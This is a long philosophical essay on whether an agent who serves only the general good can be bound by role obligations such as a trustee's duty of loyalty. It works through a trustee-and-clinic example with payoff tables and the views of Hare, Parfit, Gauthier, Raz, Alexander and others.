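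In *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, Smith instead thinks the objection is best understood as the charge that if many people tried to maximise the impartial good, they would give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everyone would be worse off. That would be a good reason not to use the general good as a decision method, but it would not explain what is wrong with a single diversion that requires the trustee to give up none of her own projects.

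### Whether one mind can hold both levels

So far the trustee has needed to accept the general good as her standard while treating her role as binding at work. Williams thought she could not do both for long. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) he argued that Sidgwick and Hare treat dispositions like loyalty as devices for producing good results, but that these dispositions work only if the people who have them do not see them that way. A loyal trustee leaves the money alone because it belongs to the beneficiary. When she steps back and regards her loyalty as a useful habit, she no longer sees things as a loyal person does, and Williams doubted that she could forget this view of herself when she returned to her desk.

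This complaint is about whether a person can believe a justification and still do what it justifies. It differs from his objection about integrity because it would apply even to someone with no deep personal commitments.

Hare replied that people already do this. In one of his examples, a father has promised to take his children on a picnic by the river in Oxford when an old friend from Australia turns up for the afternoon and wants to see the colleges. The father may decide he ought to show his friend round. If he has been brought up well, he will still feel bad about the picnic, which Hare thought was good. He remains in the habit of keeping promises even after deciding he should break this one. Hare also thought people should do most of their critical thinking when they are calm and have time, since under pressure they easily invent arguments for doing what they want.

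This seems right as psychology. Many parents know why consistent bedtimes are good for children and enforce them without going over the reasons every evening. But the father in Hare's example does break his promise. The clinic's letter creates a conflict between two ordinary principles, keeping faith and helping the sick, and Hare's theory uses critical thinking to settle such conflicts. When she thinks critically, she will find 115 on one side and 100 on the other. Hare could tell her to decide in advance that keeping faith always wins, and to distrust any later argument against it. That is good advice for someone with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, but not for someone whose rate is 1 per cent.

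Railton answered a related remark in Williams's half of Smart and Williams, that consequentialism is in serious trouble if people have to stop using it to make decisions. Railton thought that Williams exaggerated how much consequentialist thinking people would need to give up, and that even giving it up entirely would not refute the theory. He imagined an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity horribly to the extent that people do not follow a Kantian morality. Consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase their own theory from human memory. Consequentialism would still be true, because a theory's truth does not depend on whether it is useful to believe.

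The demon example shows that the theory can survive, but after a thorough conversion the agent serves Kant's principles and has forgotten the general good. She can therefore no longer be an agent who keeps a role while serving only the general good. Railton's ordinary cases are more useful here. He denies that a sophisticated consequentialist has to deceive himself. Such a person can know perfectly well why he has cultivated his habits. He just can't think about it all the time, which is true of any piece of knowledge.

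The tennis example makes this look easier than it is. Thinking about winning makes the player play worse, so his own goal gives him a reason not to do it. The trustee has no such reason to stop thinking about the clinic, because her goal is the general good and she has seen a way to increase it.

Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton also misplaces the problem with friendship. He removed the general good from Juan's motives but kept it as a condition on the relationship, and they think such conditions are part of what makes a relationship the kind it is. If Linda knew that Juan's devotion depended on its being part of the best life available to him, she might feel much as Anne did. Railton anticipated some of this. He said that most commitments depend on something, and that a critic has to show that this particular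 dependence would ruin the marriage. A beneficiary could ask the same question about his trustee's loyalty, and he would probably care less about what it depended on than about how likely it was to fail.

*The Alienation Objection* describes another strategy, which does without two levels. A utilitarian's concern for the general good can consist of direct concern for each person, so there is no impersonal motive to hide. The trustee could then care about the beneficiary for his own sake, but she would care about every patient in the same way, and the patients would gain more than he would.

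One person can hold both levels together when the alarms are unreliable. A trustee with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate can read the clinic's letter and think that some diversions would do more good, that this looks like one of them, and that about two in three that look like this would not. She has not forgotten her standard or deceived herself, and further reflection will strengthen her decision to leave the money alone. Williams's objection does not apply to her, because the reasoning that justifies her rule in general also supports following it in this case.

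If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, the same reasoning leads her to send the money. She can then keep to her role only if she avoids looking at the figures or has a character so firm that they would not change her decision. Such a character may be well worth having, especially if other people can detect it. But if the clinic's director asked why she was refusing, she could answer only that she was not the kind of trustee who sends the money, since she could not claim that it would do more good where it was.

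## Being trusted, and commitments made in advance

A firm character does more good when other people can detect it, because someone must first decide to hand over the fund. The person who sets up a trust (the settlor) wants to know what the trustee will do years later, perhaps after his death. If he learns that she serves only the general good, he can predict that she will keep the fund intact only until someone shows her a better use for it. He may then choose another trustee or not set up the trust. Diverting the fund secretly would not prevent this loss, because the settlor is reacting to her character rather than to anything she has done.

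### Hodgson's impasse

D. H. Hodgson raised a more radical worry in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967). He argued that acting on act-consequentialism would probably have worse results than following more specific moral rules, even if nobody ever misapplied it. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Ethics Handout 15*, go through his argument about a society where everyone is a perfect act-consequentialist.

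A promise is useful because the recipient can plan around it. In Hodgson's society, a promiser will keep her word only if the recipient expects her to, since otherwise keeping it does no particular good. He knows this, so he will expect her to keep it only if he thinks she believes he expects it. Neither has grounds for an expectation until the other has formed one. Hodgson concluded that such people could not make useful promises or, for the same reason, rely on each other's statements.

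Suppose the trustee promises to pay the beneficiary's school fees on 1 September. If the beneficiary relies on her and she pays, the payment does 10 units of good. If he has arranged a loan and she does not pay, the money does 4 units of good elsewhere. If she pays after he has borrowed, or does not pay when he hasn't borrowed, nobody gains.

| | He relies on the promise | He makes other plans |
|---|---|---|
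| She keeps it | 10 | 0 |
| She breaks it | 0 | 4 |

She does best to keep the promise if he relies on it and to break it if he doesn't, and he does best to rely on it only if she will keep it. Both would prefer the 10, but each has to choose in light of what the other will do. Hodgson thought their theory gave them no basis for choosing.

Peter Singer replied in *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?*, partly by looking for something that would break the tie. He found it hard to imagine a perfect act-utilitarian having a reason to lie or break a promise. He also pointed out that a statement can be true in only one way but false in many. If a traveller asks which of twenty buses goes to the station, a true answer tells him which to take, but an answer he knows is false still leaves nineteen to choose from. The handout's objections are that white lies about hats seem to do good even among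 utilitarians, and that some questions, such as whether there is a late train on Monday, have only two possible answers.

The tie-breaker does not have to be large. If the trustee believes with probability *p* that the beneficiary is relying on her, keeping the promise yields 10*p* and breaking it yields 4(1 − *p*), so she should keep it if *p* is above about 29 per cent. The same threshold applies to his estimate of whether she will pay. If each sees even a one-in-three chance that the other will cooperate, both will cooperate, and once they see this, each can be certain that the other will.

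David Lewis replied to Hodgson in 1972. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he thought Hodgson had tacitly assumed that his utilitarians could reason only from the facts given in the example. People with a past could also know, for instance, that most promises have been kept so far. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* takes Hodgson's side. It argues that we have to settle whether general practices of promising and truth-telling are possible among such utilitarians before we discuss particular promises. Both practices depend on shared expectations about language, so perhaps these people could not communicate at all.

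Philosophers still dispute how perfect act-consequentialists could start such a practice from nothing. Lewis's reply is enough for the trustee, because she lives among people who already make promises and mostly keep them. But it leaves open what kind of promise she can make. Singer suggested treating a promise as a true report of what the speaker expects to do. On this view, the trustee now thinks that keeping the fund intact will be best, predicts that she will keep it, and knows that the beneficiary will therefore count on her. According to the handout, this is closer to a practice of making predictions and may be worth less than promising. A settlor who hears "I expect to keep your son's money for him, unless something better turns up" learns what the trustee expects to do, but he probably wanted a commitment.

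Singer also argued that the value of promising gives act-utilitarians a reason to support the practice by keeping their word. Hodgson thought this conceded his point, because to build the practice people would have to form habits of doing acts their theory does not justify, and so partly give up the theory.

The trustee's case is also harder than the case of the school fees, where keeping the promise does the most good as long as the beneficiary relies on it. In the clinic case, the beneficiary relies on the trustee completely, yet diverting the tenth still does more good, 115 against 100.

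### Choosing a trustee by prediction

Suppose the settlor will entrust the fund only to someone he predicts will comply. If chosen, a complier would keep the fund intact and do 100 units of good, while a deviator would send a tenth of it to the clinic and do 115. If the settlor's predictions are right with probability *r*, a complier gets the fund with probability *r* and a deviator with probability 1 − *r*. A complier therefore does more good on average when 100*r* exceeds 115(1 − *r*), which is when *r* is above about 0.53.

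The settlor's judgement only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. If he is right 80 per cent of the time, a complier can expect to do 80 units of good and a deviator only 23. Current estimates put the accuracy of lie detectors at 70 to 80 per cent for both truthful and untruthful statements (Wapner 2024), although their real accuracy is hard to determine. Settlors rely on references and interviews instead, which may be more or less accurate.

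But the settlor has to be good at recognising both kinds of candidate. A settlor who believes nearly everybody might accept 95 per cent of compliers and 85 per cent of deviators. If the two kinds are equally common, he is right 55 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold. Yet a complier can expect to do 95 units of good and a deviator 97.75, so it is better to be a deviator.

The calculation also assumes that the fund does no good if the settlor rejects her, but in practice he would probably find someone else. If the fund would do *F* units of good without her, a complier can expect 100*r* + *F*(1 − *r*) units and a deviator 115(1 − *r*) + *Fr*. The accuracy needed for complying to do more good rises with *F*.

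| Good the fund does without her | Accuracy above which complying is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 80 | 64% |
| 90 | 71% |
| 100 | None is high enough |

In the last row, an honest colleague would look after the fund just as well, so nothing is lost if the settlor rejects a deviator, and 15 units are gained if he fails to spot one. In a town full of honest trustees, then, this argument gives her no reason to become one herself. The argument is much stronger if the other candidates are like her. If they all serve only the general good and the settlor can tell, he may leave the money in a bank account, and they all lose the chance to do 100 units of good with it.

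The settlor rejects deviators because he cares more about the beneficiary than about the clinic's patients. If he also served only the general good, he would prefer a deviator, and none of this would matter.

Suppose the trustee has become a complier and the settlor has chosen her. When the clinic's letter arrives, she already holds the fund, and nothing she does can change the prediction that led the settlor to give it to her. Diverting the tenth still yields 115, and leaving it alone still yields 100.

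Newcomb's problem has a similar gap. You can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if he foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if he foresaw that you would take both. People who take only the closed box usually end up rich. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, defended taking both, because the million is either already there or it isn't, and the choice can't change that. The trustee's case for deviating is stronger in one respect, because she can see the fund in her accounts, while someone facing Newcomb's boxes doesn't know whether the million is there.

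### Rational irrationality and blameless wrongdoing

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, examined the same gap in a case about self-interest. A man who never does what he believes will be worse for himself is stranded when his car breaks down in a desert. He offers the only other driver a large reward for taking him home, but he can't pay until they arrive. Both know that paying will be worse for him once he is home, and he can't lie convincingly, so the driver leaves him there all night. The stranded man would have been better off if he were someone who kept promises even when keeping them was worse for him.

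He cannot solve the problem by deciding in the desert that he will pay, because he knows he won't when the time comes. Parfit argued that nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do.

Parfit agreed that the man has good reason to become trustworthy if he can, but denied that this would make it rational for him to pay. In an example he based on Thomas Schelling's work, a robber threatens to shoot a father's children one by one unless the father opens his safe. The father takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so threats no longer work on him and the robber's best option is to leave. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", because taking the drug is rational but what the father does under its influence is not.

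Parfit made a parallel claim about consequentialism, using a case much like Railton's Juan. Out of love, Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a much larger one to a stranger. Parfit agreed with Railton that such an act is wrong by consequentialist standards, but added that Clare deserves no blame, because it would be wrong for her to lose the love that motivates her. He called this blameless wrongdoing.

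A complier who ignores the clinic's letter is in much the same position. She has the fund only because she is loyal, and she could hardly stop being loyal in an afternoon. On Parfit's view, she does wrong by keeping the trust, but nobody should blame her for it. This view excuses her for keeping her word, whereas a role obligation would require her to keep it.

Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, doubts that a useful motive is enough to excuse an act. He imagines a demon who will torture everyone forever unless a man takes a pill that makes him want other people to suffer. The man ought to take the pill, and it would be terrible if he later lost the desire. But if he hurts somebody for fun after taking it, his act still deserves disapproval. Chappell thinks Clare seems less blameworthy because her love aims at something good, her child's welfare. The trustee's loyalty also aims at something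 good, so on Chappell's view she is closer to Clare than to the man who took the pill. But whether the trustee deserves blame does not settle whether she ought to have sent the money.

### Intending to keep the trust

The trustee may not even be able to form the intention that the settlor is looking for. In Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A perfect brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and if you have it, the money is in your account by morning. You are then free to change your mind.

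You would gladly accept a day of illness for a million dollars, so you would drink the toxin if that were the only way to get the money. But by the afternoon you will already have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. Since you know this now, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink. You also can't intend to drink while planning to change your mind later, because then you don't really intend to drink. Kavka concluded that intentions depend on reasons for acting. The money gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and you can't form an intention just because having it would benefit you.

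The settlor's offer has the same structure. When the trustee accepts the trust, she has every reason to intend to keep the fund intact whatever happens. But if she foresees a letter like the clinic's, she also knows that she will have a reason to divert the money. So if she serves only the general good, she may be unable to promise sincerely, however useful her promise would be.

Most people could give themselves a reason to drink the toxin by promising someone else that they would, which is why Kavka's billionaire forbids such arrangements. Ross thought a promise creates a duty of its own, so he could sincerely promise to keep the trust. An agent who serves only the general good has to ask again what good keeping the promise would do.

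The trustee can still limit her later options, for example by requiring a second signature on every payment. The settlor can then trust her because she cannot divert money alone. But this requirement takes the place of her obligation. If she preserves the fund only because the bank would refuse her instructions, she is not bound by her role.

### Constrained maximisation and resolute choice

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to close the gap between disposition and act, starting from self-interest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each person does better by defecting (refusing to cooperate) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to Darwall (2022), Gauthier's theory of constrained maximisation is that people should keep the mutually beneficial agreements they can make in such situations and maximise their own utility everywhere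 else.

MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who have the same disposition, because this brings the most utility one can get from dealing with them. Second, once someone has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. The trustee needs the second step. The first resembles the selection calculation, but relies on Gauthier's claim that people can partly see through one another instead of on the settlor's predictions.

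Moving the theory from self-interest to the general good takes some care, because two agents who both serve only the general good have the same aim and so never face a prisoner's dilemma with each other. But either can face one with somebody who has a different aim. Chappell discusses an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a human wants to save lives and an alien wants only paperclips. If both cooperate, they save two billion lives and two paperclips. If both defect, they save one billion lives and one paperclip. If only the human defects, they save three billion lives and no paperclips. If only the alien defects, they save no lives and three paperclips.

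The human saves a billion more lives by defecting, whatever the alien does. Chappell concludes that if the two choices are independent, the benevolent choice is to defect. But suppose the alien can tell whether the human is disposed to cooperate, and will cooperate only if so. Being disposed to cooperate then saves two billion lives instead of one billion. Once the alien has irrevocably cooperated, however, the human could still defect and save a third billion. A constrained maximiser would cooperate anyway, letting those billion people die so that the alien gets its two paperclips.

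Edward McClennen arrived at a similar position from a general theory of rational choice over time. In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he contrasted sophisticated and resolute choosers. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do later and picks the best plan she expects to carry out. If she foresees a temptation, she may accept a loss to put it out of reach. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then sticks to it, even when, without the plan, she would now choose differently.

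Suppose the fees for the second signature reduce the good done by 3 units. A sophisticated trustee who needs it to win the settlor's confidence does 97 units of good, while a resolute trustee whom the settlor can recognise as resolute does 100. McClennen thought that resolute choosers' better results count in favour of resolute choice. This argument does not depend on self-interest, since the 3 units are a loss to the general good too. Resolute choice requires only a decision that the trustee treats as settled, not a drug or a slow change of character.

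### Whether a good disposition makes the act right

Both sides can agree that being a complier is the best disposition when predictions are accurate enough and the fund would otherwise do little good. They can also agree that once the trustee has the fund, diverting the tenth has the best results. They disagree about whether the value of her disposition makes it right to keep the fund intact.

One of Gauthier's arguments that it does comes from a dispute about nuclear deterrence, described in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001). David Lewis had accepted that it could be rational to intend to retaliate but denied that it would be rational to retaliate. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating, we cannot consistently reject the acts that the policy requires. His argument fits the trustee better than it fits the man who took the drug.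 The man's crazy behaviour is a side effect of a useful state, whereas keeping the fund intact is what the settlor chose the trustee to do. If she calls keeping it intact a mistake as soon as she has the fund, it is hard to see how she could have meant what she told him.

Parfit replied that such a policy needs only the disposition to succeed, not the later acts. The settlor hands over the fund because the trustee is disposed to keep it intact. If she later surprised everyone by losing that disposition, he would already have handed it over. Gauthier can fairly answer that she could not have planned the surprise. But even if she had to be sincere when she promised, it does not follow that keeping the promise is now right.

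Parfit also argued that Gauthier's view has unacceptable results when applied to threats. Two people share a desert island, and one has enslaved the other by threatening to blow them both up. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. Then, in a careless moment, the other man threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's view, acting on a disposition is rational whenever it was rational to acquire it, so the former slave should refuse, even though both men will die. Gauthier at first accepted this. He later added the condition that the person must still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit answered that the former slave could meet this condition because the disposition might once have saved his life, which is an odd reason for him to accept death now.

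The example also works when the aim is the general good. Suppose a gang threatens to burn down clinics unless their trustees pay. Paying does 10 units of harm, and losing a clinic does 200. The gang can judge people's characters and leaves alone anyone who would never pay, so having this disposition prevents 300 units of harm over a trustee's career. One day the gang mistakenly threatens a trustee who has it. The gang will burn down her clinic unless she pays, and nobody will ever learn how she responded. If the value of her disposition makes the resulting act right, she ought to let the clinic burn.

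Gauthier's defenders might accept that, but most people will find it much less plausible than the claim that she ought to keep her word. Parfit allowed that talk of commitment makes sense for promises, though not for threats. Yet the two dispositions are useful for the same reason. If we think the trustee is bound and the threatened woman isn't, the difference must be that the trustee gave her word to someone. An agent who serves only the general good cannot count that as a separate reason.

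Gauthier could say instead that a disposition justifies acting on it only while having it remains beneficial. That would release the woman facing the gang, but it would often release the trustee too. Parfit pointed out that trustworthiness is useful when people are negotiating agreements, but they may have to keep those agreements after the negotiating is over. The trustee would still have a reason to remain loyal only if, on the afternoon the letter arrives, she were applying for another trust and the new settlor would notice any change in her.

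The argument that people would do more good if they believed Gauthier's view doesn't help either. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with an objection to the self-interested version of this argument. If the ordinary theory of self-interest is true, then Gauthier's theory, which is incompatible with it, is false. If the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it recommends. The same applies to ethics, since a theory can be true even if believing it does harm, as Railton argued with his demon example. Even if Hodgson was right that a society of act-consequentialists would do badly, that does not refute act-consequentialism.

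Only the view that an act is right if it comes from a good disposition would give this agent a real role obligation. She would then have to leave the fund alone even though diverting the tenth would do 15 units more good. The argument for this view is not circular, because the settlor will reject deviators whether or not deviating is wrong. But the view is incompatible with step 2 of the argument for deviating, on which an agent should do the most good on each occasion. If the general good is her only reason for anything, she needs a reason to apply it to her character and not to her choice this afternoon. The better results of having that character do not give her one.

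Even then, the obligation would not cover everyone in the role. On McClennen's view, a trustee who had deceived the settlor and planned from the start to send money to the clinic would have no resolution to keep, so this argument would give him no reason to leave the fund alone. Yet most people would think he was bound at least as firmly as an honest trustee. The argument also does little to explain the obligations of a parent whose child was born without anyone first predicting what kind of parent she would be.

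## Acting on a principal's authority

In the trust deed, the settlor instructs the trustee to keep the fund for his son and pay nothing to anyone else. In an argument that appeals to trust, this instruction matters only because of the expectations it creates. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought an instruction can also settle what a person should do, so that she acts on it instead of on her own view of the case.

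### Why an instruction might replace other reasons

Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, explains that on Raz's account an authoritative directive gives someone both a reason to do what it requires and a reason not to act on at least some of the considerations against doing it. Raz called the combination a pre-emptive reason. The trustee may still think about the clinic, as long as she does not act on what she concludes.

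A directive has this force only if the person who gives it has authority. Raz's usual test for authority is the normal justification thesis, under which the settlor has authority over the trustee if she is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting his directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

The thesis does not specify what those reasons are. For an agent who serves only the general good, they are all reasons to do good, and she may do more good by following the deed than by following her own estimates. The trustee with a 10 per cent false-alarm rate was in this position. The test is whether she does better by obeying the settlor, who need not care about the clinic's patients or even know that they exist.

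She could instead give the deed extra weight, for example by treating the case for obeying as 20 per cent stronger than it looks to her. Raz rejected this. Suppose the settlor's judgement is better than hers and she has no other relevant information. When the extra weight leads her to agree with him, she makes mistakes only as often as he does. When she still overrules him, she makes mistakes as often as before, which is more often than he does. So she would do better to follow him every time.

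### Where the authority stops

Raz did not think anyone has authority over everything. A pharmacologist may know more about a drug than the legislators who banned it, so the ban may not bind her as it binds other people, although she should still defer to the law on subjects she knows less about. Similarly, the deed might settle what the trustee does with the fund, but it has no authority over how she spends her own salary.

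Raz also thought people could disregard clear mistakes without undermining authority, because recognising them does not require the deliberation that authority is meant to replace. He distinguished clear mistakes from significant ones. If the deed requires the trustee to pay fees to a school that closed ten years ago, she can see the mistake at once, however little money is involved. If it requires her to keep the whole fund in one company's shares, the mistake may be far more serious, but she might need to work through the settlor's reasons to be sure it is one.

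The instruction to pay nothing to the clinic is not a clear mistake of this kind, since it is not absurd for a father to reserve his money for his son. The trustee knows that diverting the tenth would do more good only because she has compared 115 with 100, and a pre-emptive reason rules out acting on that comparison. Raz accepted that legitimate authorities make mistakes and held that "in such cases we should conform with the directive". Quigley takes him to imply that we should obey a nearly infallible authority even if God told us that a particular command was one of its rare errors.

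An agent who serves only the general good cannot go that far. She accepted the deed's authority because it was a better guide than her own judgement, but like Smart's navigator, she knows that it is not a better guide in this case.

### Quigley's criticism

Quigley argues that Raz's theory is inconsistent for anyone, not just for consequentialists. Raz held that authority varies with each person's knowledge, that it excludes some reasons from a person's decision, and that she can use it in deciding what to do. To use it, she must know when it applies. But people often have what Quigley calls accidental expertise, which is information relevant to one case that doesn't make them experts on the subject. They can't tell whether the authority is better informed in that case without deliberating about it, and the authority is supposed to spare them that deliberation.

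In one of Quigley's examples, a government divides its territory into districts during a pandemic and bans travel between them. A woman lives beside a boundary, and someone she loves is ill and without proper care a few streets away on the other side. She has no special knowledge of epidemics and accepts that the government had to draw a line somewhere. But she has good reason to doubt that the government's expertise extends to which side of the line her street should be on. Quigley thinks she should cross.

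Raz could treat this as a clear mistake, but Quigley points out that many cases are neither obvious nor impossible to detect. If the sick person lived several hours away, the woman would have to stop at petrol stations and perhaps a hotel, and she would have to think about the risks. Quigley calls such commands suspicious and thinks people should deliberate about them, perhaps disobeying only if they are more than 75 per cent confident.

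Some figures show why he rejects Raz's argument against giving an authority extra weight. Suppose a trustee disagrees with the deed in 100 cases. In 80 of them she has only a hunch, and is right in 16 of those 80. In the other 20 she has seen the clinic's accounts, and is right in 18. As before, a justified diversion gains 15 units and a mistaken one loses 30.

| Policy | Justified diversions | Mistaken diversions | Result |
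|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the deed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow her own judgement | 34 | 66 | −1,470 |
| Deviate only when she has seen the accounts | 18 | 2 | +210 |

Raz's argument assumed that she had no other relevant information and so could not separate the 20 cases from the 80. When she can, following the deed every time is no longer the best policy. Raz might reply that the deed has no authority over her in those 20 cases. But then she would have to examine each case to find out whether the deed applies, so it would hardly replace her judgement.

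Quigley proposes that people should obey from habit instead. A cowboy riding beside a herd on a familiar path leaves the cattle alone until something frightens them, and then takes control. Similarly, a good citizen obeys the law without thinking until something unusual catches her attention. She then considers every reason, including the value of keeping the habit. One worry is that people will be biased about when to trust themselves. Quigley replies that requiring extra confidence before they do so should deal with moderate bias, and that severe bias would also distort their judgement of where Raz's authorities have authority.

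This view suits an agent who serves only the general good better than Raz's, but it doesn't give her a role obligation. The clinic's letter is the kind of thing that should interrupt her habit, and once she deliberates without excluding any reasons, she will send the money.

### Schauer's asymmetry and Alexander's gap

Whether the settlor should demand obedience is a separate question from whether the trustee should obey. The legal theorist Frederick Schauer called this difference the asymmetry of authority. Someone in authority may have good reason to insist on obedience even from people who think he is wrong, because he expects them to be mistaken too often. That doesn't mean a person who is right has a reason to obey.

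In *The Gap*, Larry Alexander (1991) calls this "the gap", a possible difference between what we have reason to do, all things considered, and what we have reason to make our rules require. "All things considered" already includes any damage that breaking a rule does to it, so a defender of obedience cannot close the gap by counting that damage again.

The gap would remain even if the settlor had no preference for his son and, like the trustee, served only the general good. Suppose he has set up 100 trusts and expects each trustee to meet one case in which diverting money seems best to her. He thinks that 40 of them will be right, gaining 15 units each, and 60 will be wrong, losing 30 each. He forbids all diversions because letting the trustees use their own judgement would lose 1,200 units overall. But our trustee knows that hers would be one of the 40, so by the standard they share, she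 is right to divert the money even though he is right to forbid it.

Like Smart's judge, he might still have good reason to dismiss her if he found out. Alexander calls this situation "highly unstable", because people find it hard to punish someone for doing what they themselves think was correct. The settlor might publish a strict rule and privately decide to spare trustees who were right to break it. But whoever carries out that private policy could face a case in which breaking it would be best, and the same problem would recur without end.

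Alexander argues that we can trust fallible people to write rules even when we don't trust them to make single decisions, because rule-makers may know more or decide under better conditions. A settlor can spend weeks on the deed with a lawyer, while the trustee may be reading the clinic's letter late on a Friday with photographs of sick children in front of her.

### Attempts to close the gap

Schauer proposed that officials should punish only the rule-breakers they think were wrong to break the rule. Alexander replied that this might encourage too many people to break rules in the mistaken belief that they were justified. It would also punish people who had made an honest mistake.

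Schauer also suggested treating rules as presumptions, which people may break only when the balance of reasons favours doing so by more than a certain weight. If the weight is 20 units, the trustee should leave the fund alone, because diverting the tenth gains only 15. But under the sole standard she should break the rule for any gain at all, so the gap remains for every gain up to 20. Reducing the weight to zero would close the gap, but it would also remove the rule, because, as Alexander points out, people get almost no guidance from a rule they should follow unless breaking it would be better, all things considered.

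A threat of punishment could change what the trustee ought to do, because harm to her counts too. If dismissal were certain and harmed her by 20 units, diverting the money would be 5 units worse than leaving it alone. But nobody will find out about her diversion. Even where discovery is certain, outweighing a larger benefit to the clinic would take a larger punishment, so the settlor would have to threaten the harshest punishments against the trustees whose diversions would do the most good.

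Schauer (1992), in *The Questions of Authority*, asks whether officials, unlike ordinary citizens, have a duty to obey the law. Hardly any citizens have agreed to obey it, but most officials have, often by swearing an oath, which is a kind of promise. Schauer notes that such an oath adds to an official's duties only if "the law" means something that can conflict with morality. If judges may count moral principles as part of the law, an official who swears to obey it has promised only to act morally. He credits the point to Fawn Hall, Oliver North's secretary during the Iran-Contra affair, who testified that "sometimes you have to go above the written law".

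The trustee also takes on no new obligation by promising to follow the deed if she reads into it an unwritten exception for the general good. If she instead reads it as the settlor wrote it, her promise can conflict with the general good, and she needs a reason to keep it when it does.

Alexander doubts that promises supply that reason. On one view he describes, promising is a valuable practice that has to be presented as creating reasons but does not create any. On another, a promise creates a reason only when the promised act would otherwise be morally indifferent, leaving aside the effects of people relying on it. He argues that nobody can acquire a duty to steal a dime by promising enough people to steal it. This is close to Godwin's argument and has the same weakness here. Keeping the fund for the beneficiary resembles stealing a dime only if keeping it is already wrong, and only someone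 who already thinks the trustee must do whatever does the most good would consider it wrong.

Other devices on Alexander's list hide the gap instead of closing it. Officials could apply a more lenient rule than the one the public is told, or people could come to overestimate the law's authority. Neither would help a trustee who already understood her situation.

Katz and Sandroni (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, give reasons to think the gap might still be closed. Franck, replying to Alexander, suspects that the gap is a starker problem in theory than in practice. He is probably right about most trustees, because they cannot tell whether they are among the 40 or the 60, but the trustee in the example can tell.

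### What the law asks of agents and trustees

The law of agency covers people who act for others, such as brokers and company directors' representatives. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative American summary: agency arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) shall act on his behalf and under his control, and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests before her own in the matters she handles for him. A trustee has similar duties but is usually not an agent in this strict sense, because she follows the trust deed and the beneficiary does not control her.

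In common-law countries, the duty of loyalty generally requires agents and trustees to act for the people they serve and to avoid conflicts of interest. Agents usually breach it by enriching themselves, but a trustee who gives the beneficiaries' money to a clinic breaches it too. Agents must also follow lawful instructions, and trustees must follow the lawful terms of the trust. Both must act with reasonable care and keep the people they serve informed.

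These duties have limits. An agent has no duty to carry out an unlawful instruction, and if she wrongfully injures somebody, it is generally no defence that her principal told her to. If the trust owns a flat with a dangerous boiler and the deed forbids spending on repairs, the trustee still may not leave the tenants at risk. In Russell's terms, the law filters reasons, admitting the tenants' safety and excluding the fact that somebody else could make better use of the money.

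An agent who serves only the general good can welcome these limits, because they remove many of the worst conflicts between her standard and her role. But the limits do not help the clinic's patients. Unlike the tenants, the patients have no legal claim on the trustee, who did not cause their illness and manages nothing that endangers them.

### Objecting, resigning and disclosing

The example gives the trustee only two options, but real trustees usually have more. She could show the beneficiary the clinic's letter and ask whether he would agree to a gift. If he is an adult, is the only person with an interest in the fund, and consents freely with full information, he can't normally complain of a breach afterwards. She could also ask a court for directions. An agent who thinks an instruction is wrong can object or openly refuse to carry it out. Linda Keen's open refusal at Chalk River allowed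 Parliament to step in.

Asking can also narrow the gap, because it gives the principal information he lacked when he made the rule. Suppose each of the 100 trustees has to ask the settlor before diverting anything. Each request takes time and trouble worth 1 unit, and the settlor judges nine in ten requests correctly.

| What the settlor allows | Justified diversions | Mistaken diversions | Result |
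|---|---|---|---|
| No diversions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any diversion the trustee thinks best | 40 | 60 | −1,200 |
| Only diversions he has approved | 36 | 6 | +260 |

The approval rule is the best of the three, though the gap remains for the four trustees whom he wrongly refuses.

A trustee who judges each act by its results will usually also do best to ask. With these figures, and if his mistakes are independent of hers, asking does more good than leaving the fund alone if she is more than about 24 per cent sure that the diversion is justified, and more good than diverting the money in secret unless she is more than about 91 per cent sure. Few real trustees could justify that much confidence. But the trustee in the example is certain, so a secret diversion gains 15 units and asking has an expected gain of only 12.5.

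Resigning does not get the clinic any money. Another trustee will take over the fund and keep it intact, so the total stays at 100, minus the cost of replacing her. Resigning does more good when the role requires her to cause harm that her successor would not, or when her resignation makes the principal reconsider. If the successor would do more harm, as in George's case, an agent who serves only the general good may have to stay in a job that other people would leave on principle.

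Still, resigning is different from deviating. A trustee who resigns gives up her power over the fund together with her duties, but one who secretly diverts money keeps the power, which she has only because other people think she accepts the duties. Unlike the batter who drops his bat to save a child, who takes nothing from the game, she takes part of the fund. So an agent can be free to leave a role and still be bound by its duties while she stays. But this does not show that she ought to respect the difference between resigning and deviating. If the general good is her only standard, keeping the power without the duties counts against her only if somebody ends up worse off overall.

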